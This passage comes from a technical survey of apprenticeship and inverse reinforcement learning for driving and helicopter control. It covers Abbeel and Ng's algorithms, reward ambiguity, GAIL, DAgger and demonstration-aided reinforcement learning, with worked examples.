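The projection version replaces this calculation with a simple geometric update. It keeps a point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mix of the learner's policies so far, and sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. These weights reward whatever the learner has done less than the expert and penalise whatever it has done more. After training a new policy on them, the algorithm moves μ̄ along the line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to μ_E.

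Suppose the expert is at (0.2, 8.0) and a random starting policy is at (2, 3). The first weights are (−1.8, 5), which mostly reward time in the right lane. The best policy under these weights might stay in that lane even when it is blocked, and end up at (1, 9). On the line through the two policies, the point closest to the expert is about (1.14, 8.16), so the next weights are (−0.94, −0.16). The learner now has enough right-lane time, so the new reward is mostly a penalty for collisions. After one round, the distance to the expert has fallen from 5.3 to 0.95.

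No single policy in this example achieves (1.14, 8.16). To get that average, the car would have to choose a policy at random before each trip, with an 86% chance of using the new one and a 14% chance of using the random starting policy, which passengers would presumably find unacceptable. Abbeel and Ng also allow the designer to examine the policies and choose one. The designer then has to recognise good driving, which is easier than writing down the reward weights. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert's return, and a small extension limits the number to examine to k + 1.

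Both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

For 15 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is about 1.1 million rounds, ignoring the constant. This is a worst case, and the highway experiment used 30 rounds.

The expert's feature expectations also have to come from a limited number of drives. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of drives m satisfies

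m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so a more complicated road does not by itself require more demonstrations. Greater precision, however, requires many more. With two features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound rises from about 6,700 drives for ε = 0.51 to 4.4 million for ε = 0.02. Far fewer may be enough in practice. On a 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few regions, the learner approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's moves took many more.

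### Five driving styles

In the highway experiment, the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, which was sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. Five features recorded the car's lateral position, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

Abbeel or Ng demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. They then ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred lanes further to the right, while "nasty" hit as many cars as possible. Two other styles favoured the right-hand side of the road. One left the right lane to avoid cars, and the other returned to it to hit them. The fifth style stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars.

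| Style (Abbeel and Ng) | Demonstrator's time in collision | Learned policy's time in collision | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learned policies recognisably reproduced all five styles. Abbeel and Ng could not score them against a true reward because nobody had specified one. The nasty policy spent even more time in collision than its teacher did, as expected if the algorithm had correctly inferred that the teacher was seeking collisions. Apprenticeship learning therefore has no safety standard apart from the demonstrator's behaviour.

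The middle-lane driver was indifferent to collisions, but the inferred weight on them is slightly positive. This hardly matters on this highway, because the weight on the middle lane is much larger, at 0.81. On a road without a middle lane, the same reward could favor driving that causes collisions. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory provides guarantees about the policy's performance but not about the weights.

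### Many rewards explain the same driving

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the learner cannot rule out any reward that has the same optimal actions as the true reward.

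A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none, provided mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much reward it loses. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under the standard model of such mistakes, two kinds of ambiguity remain besides the unknown rewards for transitions the demonstrator can never reach.

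Potential-based shaping makes the inferred reward ambiguous because it changes the reward without changing the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless for a learner that only needs a policy for the same task, but it can mislead a person who reads the inferred reward to find out what the driver cares about. On the five-cell road, a driver who heads straight for the goal fits the plain goal reward and the version shaped with a potential of three times the cell number equally well. The shaped version subtracts 0.9 for every step the car waits in cell 3, although the driver may not mind waiting.

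The other ambiguity is more dangerous for a car. When rewards depend on an action's outcome, the learner can determine only the average reward over the possible outcomes. Suppose hard braking makes the car skid 10% of the time on a dry road. A penalty of 10 for skidding and a penalty of 1 for every hard braking both average 1 per hard braking, so the learner cannot tell them apart from demonstrations on dry roads. If the chance of a skid rises to 50% on a wet road, the average penalty is 5 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. If the first reward is correct, a car that learned the second would brake hard too readily in the rain.

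Demonstrations also contain little information about states that a good driver avoids. An optimal driver's record shows that entering those states is not worthwhile, but it may not show by how much. If the driver declines the overtaking manoeuvre described earlier, which adds 2 to the return and crashes 1% of the time, the penalty for a crash must be more than 200, but it could be 201 or a million. Those two penalties would lead the car to opposite decisions about a manoeuvre that gains 5 with the same risk.

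In principle, asking people to compare short stretches of driving can settle such questions. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition if people's errors follow a particular formula. In practice, comparisons are limited, and people's errors probably don't follow the formula exactly.

### Flawed drivers and missing features

The guarantee is only that performance will be close to the demonstrator's, so a consistent fault looks like a preference. If the driver follows too closely on every trip, short gaps will be acceptable under the inferred reward.

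Inconsistent drivers cause a different problem, because there may be no single reward that makes their behaviour look clearly best. Matching their feature expectations can then require a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures match equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features while otherwise favouring no path over another. When actions have predictable results, this gives

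P(path) ∝ exp(w·f)

where f is the total of each feature along the path. A path whose reward is lower by 2 is e², or about 7.4, times less likely. An occasional poor choice therefore counts as noise and doesn't contradict the inferred reward. Training raises the weight of a feature when the demonstrators accumulate more of it than the model predicts, and lowers it when they accumulate less.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to route choice. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, and described each route by 22 features such as road type and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the route predicted by the best competing inverse method shared 77.7%.

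This is good evidence that the method can infer preferences from imperfect behaviour on a large scale, but it concerns navigation, where a wrong turn adds a few minutes to the trip. For steering, a policy that samples from the distribution would be risky. If a plan that ends in a crash has a reward 5 lower than a safe one, the car would still choose it about once for every 148 times it chose the safe plan. A designer could instead have the car always take the plan with the highest inferred reward, but its safety would then depend on how accurate that reward is.

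A missing feature is harder to detect than a bad driver. Suppose an expert always gives cyclists 1.5 metres of room, but no feature measures that distance. A policy that passes them at 30 centimetres can still match the expert perfectly on every listed feature. More demonstrations would not help, because the algorithm would discard the passing distance from those too. The features in the highway experiment included distances only to cars in the same lane.

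Abbeel and Ng show that performance degrades in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features fail to capture in any state. Even a small omission can add up over a long drive. If the missing cyclist term is worth between −0.1 and 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, its discounted total lies between −10 and 10. A learner that matches the listed features exactly could therefore fall short of the expert by as much as 20.

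### From a simulated highway to recorded traffic

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) described an early application, a robotic car in a parking lot, in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. A path planner's objective combines many weighted cost terms, both for the overall route and for smoothing the path, and engineers usually tune the weights by hand. Abbeel and colleagues inferred them from a few demonstrated trajectories. This approach suits a planner well because the planner can calculate the path that each set of weights produces without testing it on the car.

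*Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, by Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, kept the projection algorithm but trained a DQN in each round to handle a state space far too large for a table. The simulated car had 13 distance sensors with 16 possible readings each, which gives 2⁵² combinations. It drove at constant speed on a three-lane highway with at most two other cars ahead, and could go straight or steer 15 degrees to either side. With 90 demonstrations and six rounds of 3,000 training iterations, the car avoided walls and obstacles in every test scenario.

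However, one side sensor's inferred weight was highest at the shortest distance, because the expert liked to drive in the lane next to the wall. The features recorded only that an obstacle was present, so the reward would apparently also favour driving right beside another car. Distances that never occurred during the experiments received a weight of 0, which makes unfamiliar situations neutral when caution might be more appropriate.

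The maximum entropy method is also hard to scale, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible paths. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) approximate the total over all paths by generating a limited set of feasible, smooth trajectories. If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. They fit these probabilities to recorded human driving to infer a separate reward function for each driver. They also built an interactive environment based on the recordings, so that their estimates account for how drivers affect one another.

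Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does not need hand-picked features. A neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the human's, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The policy is trained to minimise log D, where D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. Suppose the learner tailgates three times as often as people do. The best estimate for tailgating is D = 3/4, so log D is −0.29, while behaviour that is equally common in both has D = 1/2 and a log D of −0.69. Because tailgating has the higher value, training makes the learner tailgate less until the frequencies match.

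Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues tested this on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a 640-metre stretch of highway in Los Angeles (*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2020). They trained on the first 15 minutes and tested on the rest. Behaviour cloning predicted drivers well over short periods, but its errors accumulated and its cars left the road. GAIL policies stayed on the road for long stretches and had lower collision rates than cloned policies of the same design.

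The collision rates are hard to interpret as absolute numbers. A rule-based driver designed not to collide crashed about as often as the best GAIL policy, probably because the surrounding cars followed recorded paths and did not fully react to it. When a policy trained to control one car controlled many at once, its driving quickly got worse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reduced this problem by training one shared policy on many cars together, up to 100 in the final phase.

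Bhattacharyya and colleagues supplemented imitation with hand-written penalties of R for a collision or for leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. In a smoother version, the braking penalty began at 2 metres per second squared and reached R/4 at 2.5. The penalties reduced collisions, road departures and hard braking, and made the simulated trajectories closer to the human ones. This is fairly direct evidence that, at least in simulation, adding an explicit safety reward to demonstrations works better than using demonstrations alone.

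Another experiment used four kinds of simulated driver, including aggressive and passive ones. Plain GAIL preserved a driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average of all four styles. A version that first inferred the style from a short sample of the driver's behaviour stayed accurate for longer. Averaging matters for safety because an aggressive driver's speed and a cautious driver's lane changes may each be safe only when combined with the rest of that driver's style.

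Driving research in 2025 and 2026 often gets its rewards from sources other than demonstrated driving, as *DriveVLM-RL* and *CARE-Drive* did. These examples suggest that no form of inverse reinforcement learning has displaced designed rewards, though they don't establish which form is now the most common.

### Training again for every guess

In the original algorithm, each new guess at the reward requires solving another reinforcement-learning problem. Abbeel and Ng solved theirs on a discretised model of the highway, so the 30 rounds took only computing time. A car that had to learn by trial and error, at the earlier figure of 48 crashes per 20 hours of practice, would crash 1,440 times in 30 rounds of that length. Starting each round from the previous policy should shorten the practice, but the learner also has to drive with every new policy, good or bad, to measure its feature expectations.

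GAIL alternates between updating the policy and the discriminator, so it doesn't solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each guess at the reward. It still requires a lot of simulated driving. The two training phases that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for their shared policy total 18 million state-action pairs, or 500 hours in the simulator at ten steps a second.

None of these methods makes that practice safe, because the demonstrations only determine what the learner should aim for. The reinforcement-learning step still explores without regard for safety unless something else restrains it. In a paper published a year later, Abbeel and Ng addressed this problem by using the teacher's demonstrations in place of deliberate exploration.

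## Letting demonstrations replace deliberate exploration

*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) considers a learner that is given the reward but has to find out how the vehicle responds to its actions. In their earlier work on a simulated highway, the learner knew how the car would respond to each action and had to infer the reward.

The standard approach at the time was to explore deliberately. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm steers towards states and actions that its model predicts poorly, until the model is accurate in every state the learner can reach. Abbeel and Ng point out that for a real helicopter, those states include ones that lead to a crash. They claim that a learner with a competent demonstrator never needs to explore this way.

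### The loop

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task several times. The learner records every state and action and averages the teacher's total reward.
2. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to all the data so far.
3. It computes the best policy for that model, or one very close to the best.
4. It runs this policy several times on the real system and records what happens.
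5. If the average reward is close enough to the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

When the set of states is finite, the model is a table of frequencies. If hard braking on a wet bend led to a skid in 3 of 20 recorded cases, the model sets the probability of a skid at 15%.

Every run is the learner's best attempt at the task, given what it knows so far. Abbeel and Ng think a client who pays for each test would much prefer this to experiments that only gather data. They note that control engineers already do something similar by hand. When a controller works in the simulator but fails in reality, the engineers adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure, then design a new controller.

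### Why the failures run out

The argument depends on how accurate the model has to be. Suppose that for a certain set of state-action pairs, the model's probability for any outcome is within ε of the true one, and that a policy strays outside this set in at most a share η of trials. Then the policy's predicted total reward differs from its real one by at most

H²εR_max + ηHR_max

where H is the number of steps in a trial and R_max is the largest reward for one step. With H = 100, R_max = 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the prediction is off by at most 2 points out of 100. The model can be completely wrong about places the policy hardly ever visits.

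Suppose the teacher earns 80 points. The demonstrations cover the states and actions the teacher often visits, so the model predicts the teacher's score accurately, say at 79. The learner then picks the best policy according to the model. It could have picked the teacher's policy, so the model must predict at least 79 points for the one it did pick. If that policy actually earns only 50, the model overestimated it by at least 29 points. By the bound above, an error that large is possible only if the policy regularly visits state-action pairs that the model predicts poorly. The failed runs therefore collect data on those pairs. Each pair needs a limited number of visits before the model is accurate there, and there are finitely many pairs, so the learner can fail only a limited number of times.

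The model must keep predicting the teacher's result accurately after the learner adds data from its own failures. This is harder to guarantee than it seems, because nobody chose in advance the policies that produced those data. For continuous states, Abbeel and Ng let an imaginary adversary choose all the later data. They show that, given enough demonstrations at the start, a wrong model would still be exponentially unlikely to fit the data as well as the right one.

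The learner therefore explores only by mistake. The best policy for a flawed model tends to favour whatever the model overestimates, and a real run corrects the error. Nothing corrects the opposite error, because if the model underestimates an overtaking manoeuvre that the teacher never tried, the car never tries it either. The loop can beat the teacher, but the theorem only guarantees a result at most a chosen margin α below the teacher's. A commentary on the paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, raises a related concern about "double approximation", since the learner computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, and the question of whether merging the two steps would work better.

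The teacher doesn't have to be consistently good. According to Abbeel and Ng, the proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the right states.

### Assumptions about the dynamics

The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the problem but can still be very large. Even for the simple five-cell road, with two actions, ten-step trials and rewards between 0 and 1, the proof requires about 1.9 trillion demonstrations and allows almost 900 billion rounds to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95% probability. These are worst-case figures that no one would use to plan an experiment, and they grow with the cube of the number of states. For the car of Sharifzadeh and colleagues, which has 2⁵² possible sensor readings, that factor alone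 is about 10⁴⁷.

For continuous states, Abbeel and Ng assume instead that the dynamics have the form

x' = Aφ(x) + Bu + w

where x is the present state, x' the next one, u the control input, φ a known list of features, and w Gaussian noise. The learner estimates the matrices A and B by regression, and the number of rounds is then polynomial in the dimension of the state. The features can be nonlinear, so this form covers more than it appears to, including a helicopter model that Ng and others had used. It suits traffic less well. The car ahead either brakes or doesn't, which gives two clusters of outcomes instead of one bell curve, and contact between two cars changes their motion abruptly.

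Both versions also assume that each trial starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one.

### How safe the test runs are

Abbeel and Ng make only cautious claims about safety. They write that policies that try to do well "tend to be more benign" than exploration, and that one can try their procedure on a helicopter "much more safely". Their theorem does not cover safety, and a crash enters the proof only as a trial with a low total reward, followed by another trial.

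Suppose the teacher takes a bend at 40 to 60 km/h, and at those speeds the car follows the steering almost perfectly. A linear model predicts that the car will do the same at 90 km/h. If the reward favours short trips, the policy that is best according to the model takes the bend at 90, and the car leaves the road, even though the learner wasn't deliberately exploring the limits of its tyres. After the crash, the model improves and the learner probably won't repeat that mistake, but it may make another one on ice.

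The theorem limits the number of failed policies, but the learner runs each one many times to measure its average reward. In the small example above, the proof requires about 417,000 runs per policy. A sensible designer would stop after the first crash, but that would make the measured average, and therefore the guarantee, less reliable than the proof requires.

Demonstrating can be dangerous too. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened while a human pilot was exploring by hand. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. None of the many dozens of policies their learner had tried deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth like that.

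The best practical evidence for the loop also comes from helicopters. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used it to teach a radio-controlled helicopter flips, rolls and "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle while pitched steeply. The first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, even though it was built from five minutes of upright flight. The funnels took two rounds of the loop, and the team reports never needing more than three. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later extended the approach to "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre in aerobatics, using only demonstrations of flips.

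Three rounds is far fewer than 900 billion, so the loop can work much better than its proof guarantees. But the five minutes of flight data came from a pilot who swept each control back and forth at varying frequencies to show how the helicopter responded, so a skilled human did the deliberate exploration instead of the learner.

Abbeel and colleagues also found that a controller that was optimal in the simulator could be unstable in the air. It switched its controls rapidly between low and high values until they penalised such changes. When they inferred reward weights from the pilot's flights, controllers using the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so they adjusted the weights by hand. Even an optimal policy can therefore be unsafe if the reward or the model is flawed.

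### A lock that one demonstration opens

Abbeel and Ng's theorem covers dynamics that a learner with enough freedom to explore could also have discovered efficiently on its own. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) showed that a teacher can make otherwise intractable problems learnable. Its example is a combination lock with n switches and a single setting that opens it. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and each failed attempt rules out just one. Trying them all at one per second takes twelve days, and each additional switch doubles the time. One demonstration reveals the whole combination. The highway exit that a car can reach only by moving right three times in a row poses a smaller version of the same problem.

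The difference comes from what a learner does when it is uncertain. In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, the learner can answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but otherwise its predictions must be correct. This suits a learner without a teacher, because every "I don't know" marks something to explore. On the lock, however, it would have to give that answer for nearly every setting. In the older mistake-bound framework, the learner always makes a prediction and is allowed a limited number of mistakes. It can predict that no setting opens the lock, which is wrong only once. On its own, such a learner would never try any setting, but a teacher can supply the one case it gets wrong.

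The same method works if some of the switches are irrelevant. Suppose a car must learn when it can turn left at a junction. In the first demonstration, the light is green, the oncoming lane is empty, the crossing is clear and the road is dry. The learner assumes that all four conditions are necessary. When the teacher later turns left in the rain, the learner drops the dry road from the list. Each useful demonstration removes at least one condition, so with n conditions the learner needs at most about n demonstrations.

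Walsh and colleagues combine the two frameworks in what they call a mistake-bounded predictor, which also allows for noisy outcomes. After each of the learner's attempts, the teacher can demonstrate the task from the same starting state, so the demonstrations no longer all have to come at the beginning. The researchers prove that the number of useful demonstrations is polynomial if the learner can predict both transitions and rewards with a limited number of mistakes.

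The proof divides attempts into three cases, called explore, exploit and explain. If the learner's prediction of its own score is badly wrong, its run has probably encountered something the model gets wrong, and it learns from that (explore). If it does about as well as the teacher, there is nothing to fix (exploit). Otherwise, the learner predicts its own score correctly but does worse than the teacher. For example, it might predict 50 points and earn 50, while the teacher earns 80. The learner chose the best plan it could find in its model, so the teacher's plan must score 50 or less in the model. The teacher's demonstration will therefore very probably contain something the model gets wrong (explain). Exploring and explaining both correct mistakes in the model, which has a limited number of them.

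In a simulated taxi task on a 5-by-5 grid, a learner given 4 to 7 demonstrations reached the best policy sooner than a leading method that learned without a teacher. A small Lego robot learned a physical version of the task from 5 demonstrations and 159 learning steps, or from 10 demonstrations and 516 steps when it also had to learn how walls affected its movement. The researchers gave the robot a list of the conditions that might matter, but identifying those conditions is a large part of the problem in traffic.

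The learner at the junction is cautious because it turns only if every condition on its list holds. It errs by missing opportunities to turn, which makes it a good model for a car. However, the theorem also covers learners that err by acting when they should not. When the cautious learner in one of the proofs sees no plan that could work, it asks for a demonstration by acting at random until the episode ends, or by ending the episode if possible. A car would have to take the second option, by pulling over.

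### Saving the teacher for the hard parts

A learner that never explores needs a demonstration for everything, including things it could easily find out itself. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) proposes a learner that can recognize when it doesn't know what will happen, but can also make wrong predictions. Where it doesn't know, it assumes the best possible reward and explores. Elsewhere it trusts its predictions, which can be too pessimistic, and relies on the teacher to correct them.

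The teacher also has to know when to step in, because responding to every poor performance would mean giving demonstrations while the learner was still exploring usefully. So before each episode, the learner reports its expected total reward, and the teacher demonstrates only if this is clearly below what the teacher earns. For example, a teacher who earns 80 points and accepts a shortfall of 10 might step in whenever the learner's expected total is below 75.

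In 28 of 30 trials of a simulated block-stacking task, one demonstration taught the learner which conditions each action required, and it then worked out by itself how reliable the actions were. In a hunting game, the teacher expertly killed a monster but ignored the berries that also earned points. The learner discovered the berries on its own, received demonstrations of hunting, and ended up doing both. A learner that relied only on the teacher rarely learned to pick berries, and one without a teacher spent most of its time exploring uselessly.

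This division of labour is efficient, but dangerous for a car. A learner that expects 95 points because it hasn't learned that red lights matter gets no demonstration. Walsh and colleagues intend the teacher to "stand back" and let an overconfident student learn from its own mistakes. They assume that demonstrations are far harder to obtain than the learner's own practice, which is reasonable for stacking blocks, but on a road the overconfident student most needs a teacher.

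### Three ways to instruct a highway car

Subramanian's thesis includes one of the few studies to compare several kinds of instruction on the same driving task. The task is the three-lane highway with off-road strips described at the beginning. An instructor watches the car and can freeze the simulation at any time by clicking on the window. It resumes when the instructor presses a key.

One of the two learners used Q-learning, and the other used R-Max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that builds a model of its environment. R-Max assumes that an action in a given state earns the highest possible reward until the number of times it has tried that action there passes a threshold. It then replaces the assumption with what it has observed and recomputes its policy. R-Max therefore explores thoroughly, which Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid. With a threshold of five, it might have to crash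 15 times to learn that staying in lane behind a short gap is fatal in all three lanes.

Subramanian tested three kinds of instruction. A motivational instructor replaced the reward function with praise and blame, and the car received 0 whenever the instructor did nothing. A directive instructor overruled the car's action, while the reward came from an ordinary reward function. An associative instructor sorted states into groups that call for the same action, such as all states in which moving right avoids a collision. Each new state went into the current group until the instructor chose another, which saved effort.

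| Instruction (Subramanian) | Who taught | Q-learning | R-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and blame | Two people | Learned slowly and explored little | Learned much faster |
| Chosen actions | Subramanian | Learned faster than from praise and blame | Explored needlessly and required many corrections |
| Groups of similar states | Two people | Did well with few cars, poorly with more | Quickly reached the best policy |

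The measures were the number of steps before the car drove optimally and the number of times the instructor had to intervene. For the grouping method, the thesis describes the first measure as steps in one place and collisions in another, so it is unclear whether that result concerns learning speed or safety.

R-Max's exploration helped learning with two kinds of instruction and hindered it with the other, probably because overruling an action prevents a crash without showing the learner that there would have been one. If the car chooses to stay in lane behind a short gap and the instructor moves it left, "stay" remains untried, so R-Max still gives it the highest possible value and proposes it again the next time. Similarly, Subramanian noticed as the instructor that a car given only good directions did not learn what a bad outcome was. He found it important to let the car experience a negative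 reward on purpose, which on a real road might mean a deliberate near miss.

The people who gave praise and blame often did so before the car acted, to protect it from imminent danger, as Thomaz and Breazeal's teachers did in the simulated kitchen. They also tended to punish the car when their rewards had no visible effect, although the Q-learner only needed more time. Those who grouped states for three or four minutes found it hard to express themselves in numbers and would have preferred to speak. Subramanian concluded that R-Max with grouping worked best, but recommended R-Max with praise and blame as a compromise because it comes more naturally to people.

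Each method had one or two instructors, so differences between the methods could easily come from differences between the people. Subramanian compares the two learners with each other under each kind of instruction but doesn't describe a car that learned without an instructor, so the study can't show how much time the teaching saved or how many crashes it prevented.

The study also assumes that the instructor always knows the right action. This is plausible in a simulation with two oncoming cars, three possible moves and unlimited time to think. Any trouble therefore probably comes from the learner or the interface rather than bad advice, which makes the task reasonable for studying how a learner's exploration interacts with a form of teaching. But a moving car can't wait for each keystroke, as the simulation did.

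## Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning

A teacher who records drives before training begins doesn't have to keep up with the learner during it. The simplest way to use these recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the teacher's action in each state. Cloning needs no reward and no practice driving, so the car can't crash during training, but its problems appear only when the cloned policy has to drive.

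### Why small errors grow

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, was an early driving policy of this kind. A small neural network mapped a low-resolution camera image of the road to one of 45 steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. The first version trained on artificial road images, and later versions trained on a few minutes of recordings of a person steering a van. Because a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, the recordings rarely show the van near the edge or the steering that would bring it back. Pomerleau therefore added images altered to show the road as it would look if the van had drifted to one side, and paired each with a steering direction that would correct the drift.

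Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the states the teacher visits (ε = 0.01), and a drive has T = 100 decisions. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the average drive would contain Tε = 1 mistake. But a mistake can take the car into states the teacher never visited, where the policy has no examples and may get every later decision wrong. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the worst-case bound on mistakes therefore grows as T²ε, which here is 100, or every decision in the drive.

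This worst case requires the errors to come early. Suppose a policy always gets the first decision wrong but would get the other 99 right in the teacher's states. It has the same average error rate, but its first mistake can spoil the entire drive. If instead every decision is equally likely to go wrong and the car never recovers from a mistake, the policy makes about 37 mistakes on average.

More data lowers ε but doesn't necessarily show the learner how to recover. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex traffic, even with a separate perception system to interpret sensor data and a controller to carry out the policy's plans. Like Pomerleau, they altered the demonstrations, in their case to create situations such as collisions and road departures. Copying those outcomes would teach the policy to crash, so they also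 penalized them during training, and the resulting policy drove a real car.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's mistakes

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action would have been right in each of those states.
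4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and return to step 2.

The guarantee depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the total cost of the best learned policy exceeds the teacher's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. If the teacher can always get the car back on course within three decisions, u is 3 and the bound is 3 instead of 100. If one wrong action can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u is 100 and the bound is no better than for cloning. ε also stays large unless the policy can reproduce the teacher's answers in all the states it visits.

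Step 2 is dangerous on a road. The first policy to drive has seen only good driving, so its errors are likely to compound, and the most informative states are those where the car is already in trouble. The original algorithm can reduce this risk by letting the teacher choose some of the actions at random points in early rounds, but the teacher may not be in control when the car is in danger. A later variant, human-gated DAgger, lets the teacher take the wheel when the car gets into danger.

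### Where to put a demonstration

DAgger learns only from the teacher's choices, so it doesn't reward a policy for driving better than the teacher. Reinforcement learning does, and demonstrations can reduce the trial and error it requires. *Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1997), one of the first studies of the combination, found that how much demonstrations help depends on which part of the learner they initialise.

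In Schaal's main task, a simulated learner had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build momentum. Schaal used five successful demonstrations from a teacher to initialise the policy, the value function (the estimated return from each state) or the model of how the pendulum responds.

A learner with a primed policy could swing the pendulum up immediately, but took as long to learn to balance it as a learner without demonstrations. Priming the value function or the model gave no noticeable advantage. According to Schaal, this is because a good value function requires dense exploration of the whole state space, and five demonstrations cover little of it.

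The model became useful when the learner also practised inside it. After each real trial, the learner ran five simulated ones, and with a model primed by demonstrations it mastered the task in two or three real trials. Abbeel and Ng's loop uses demonstrations in much the same way, to supply the first model of the vehicle.

Schaal also had a robot arm balance a pole. It needed 10 to 20 trials without a demonstration, but only one after watching a person do it for 30 seconds. In simulation, a primed policy had worked well for this easier task. On the robot, the policy was hard to extract from the demonstration because the visual data arrived about 120 milliseconds late and people's movements depend partly on internal states that no camera records. The physics of the pole was easier to learn. Drivers also act on what they remember and expect, so a recording of positions and steering angles leaves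 out part of their policy.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Priming affects only the start of training. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) point out in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* that cloning and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, which makes it hard to switch from one to the other without losing performance. Several methods therefore keep using the demonstrations throughout training.

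Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which Hester and colleagues developed for Atari games, stores the demonstrations permanently in the replay buffer alongside the learner's own experience. Lin's learner had already replayed a teacher's lessons in this way. However, the buffer contains no direct evidence about actions that nobody took. Suppose the teacher always brakes behind a queue and no one has tried accelerating there. If the network values braking at 5 and accelerating at 9, the greedy policy would accelerate.

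The method corrects this with a margin loss:

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The maximum runs over all actions a, a_E is the teacher's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed positive number for the others. With a margin of 1, the loss in the example is (9 + 1) − 5 = 5. It reaches 0 only when braking is rated at least 1 higher than accelerating, so the learner can learn to rate braking higher without first crashing into the queue. However, in recorded states the loss keeps pushing the learner towards the teacher's action, even if the learner has since found a better one. It also has no direct effect in states the teacher never visited.

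Goecks and colleagues use a similar combination for continuous actions such as steering angles. They first train the actor and the critic on demonstrations, then continue training with batches that are each 25% demonstrations and 75% the learner's own experience. This method outperformed either cloning or reinforcement learning alone in the two kinds of task they tested.

It is less certain whether imitation has to continue after the initial training. Goecks and colleagues describe an earlier method, demonstration augmented policy gradient, which combined cloning at the start with an imitation term during reinforcement learning. In three of four tasks with a simulated robot hand, cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as the combined method. They cite this as evidence for imitation in both phases, but most of the benefit in those three tasks seems to have come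 from the initial cloning.

### Potentials from demonstrations

A demonstration can also supply the potential for reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the designer applies it correctly. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that Brys and colleagues published in 2015. It places a Gaussian bell curve on every state-action pair in the demonstrations. The potential of an action is then high if the teacher took the same action in a similar state:

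Φ(s, a) = max exp(−d²/2)

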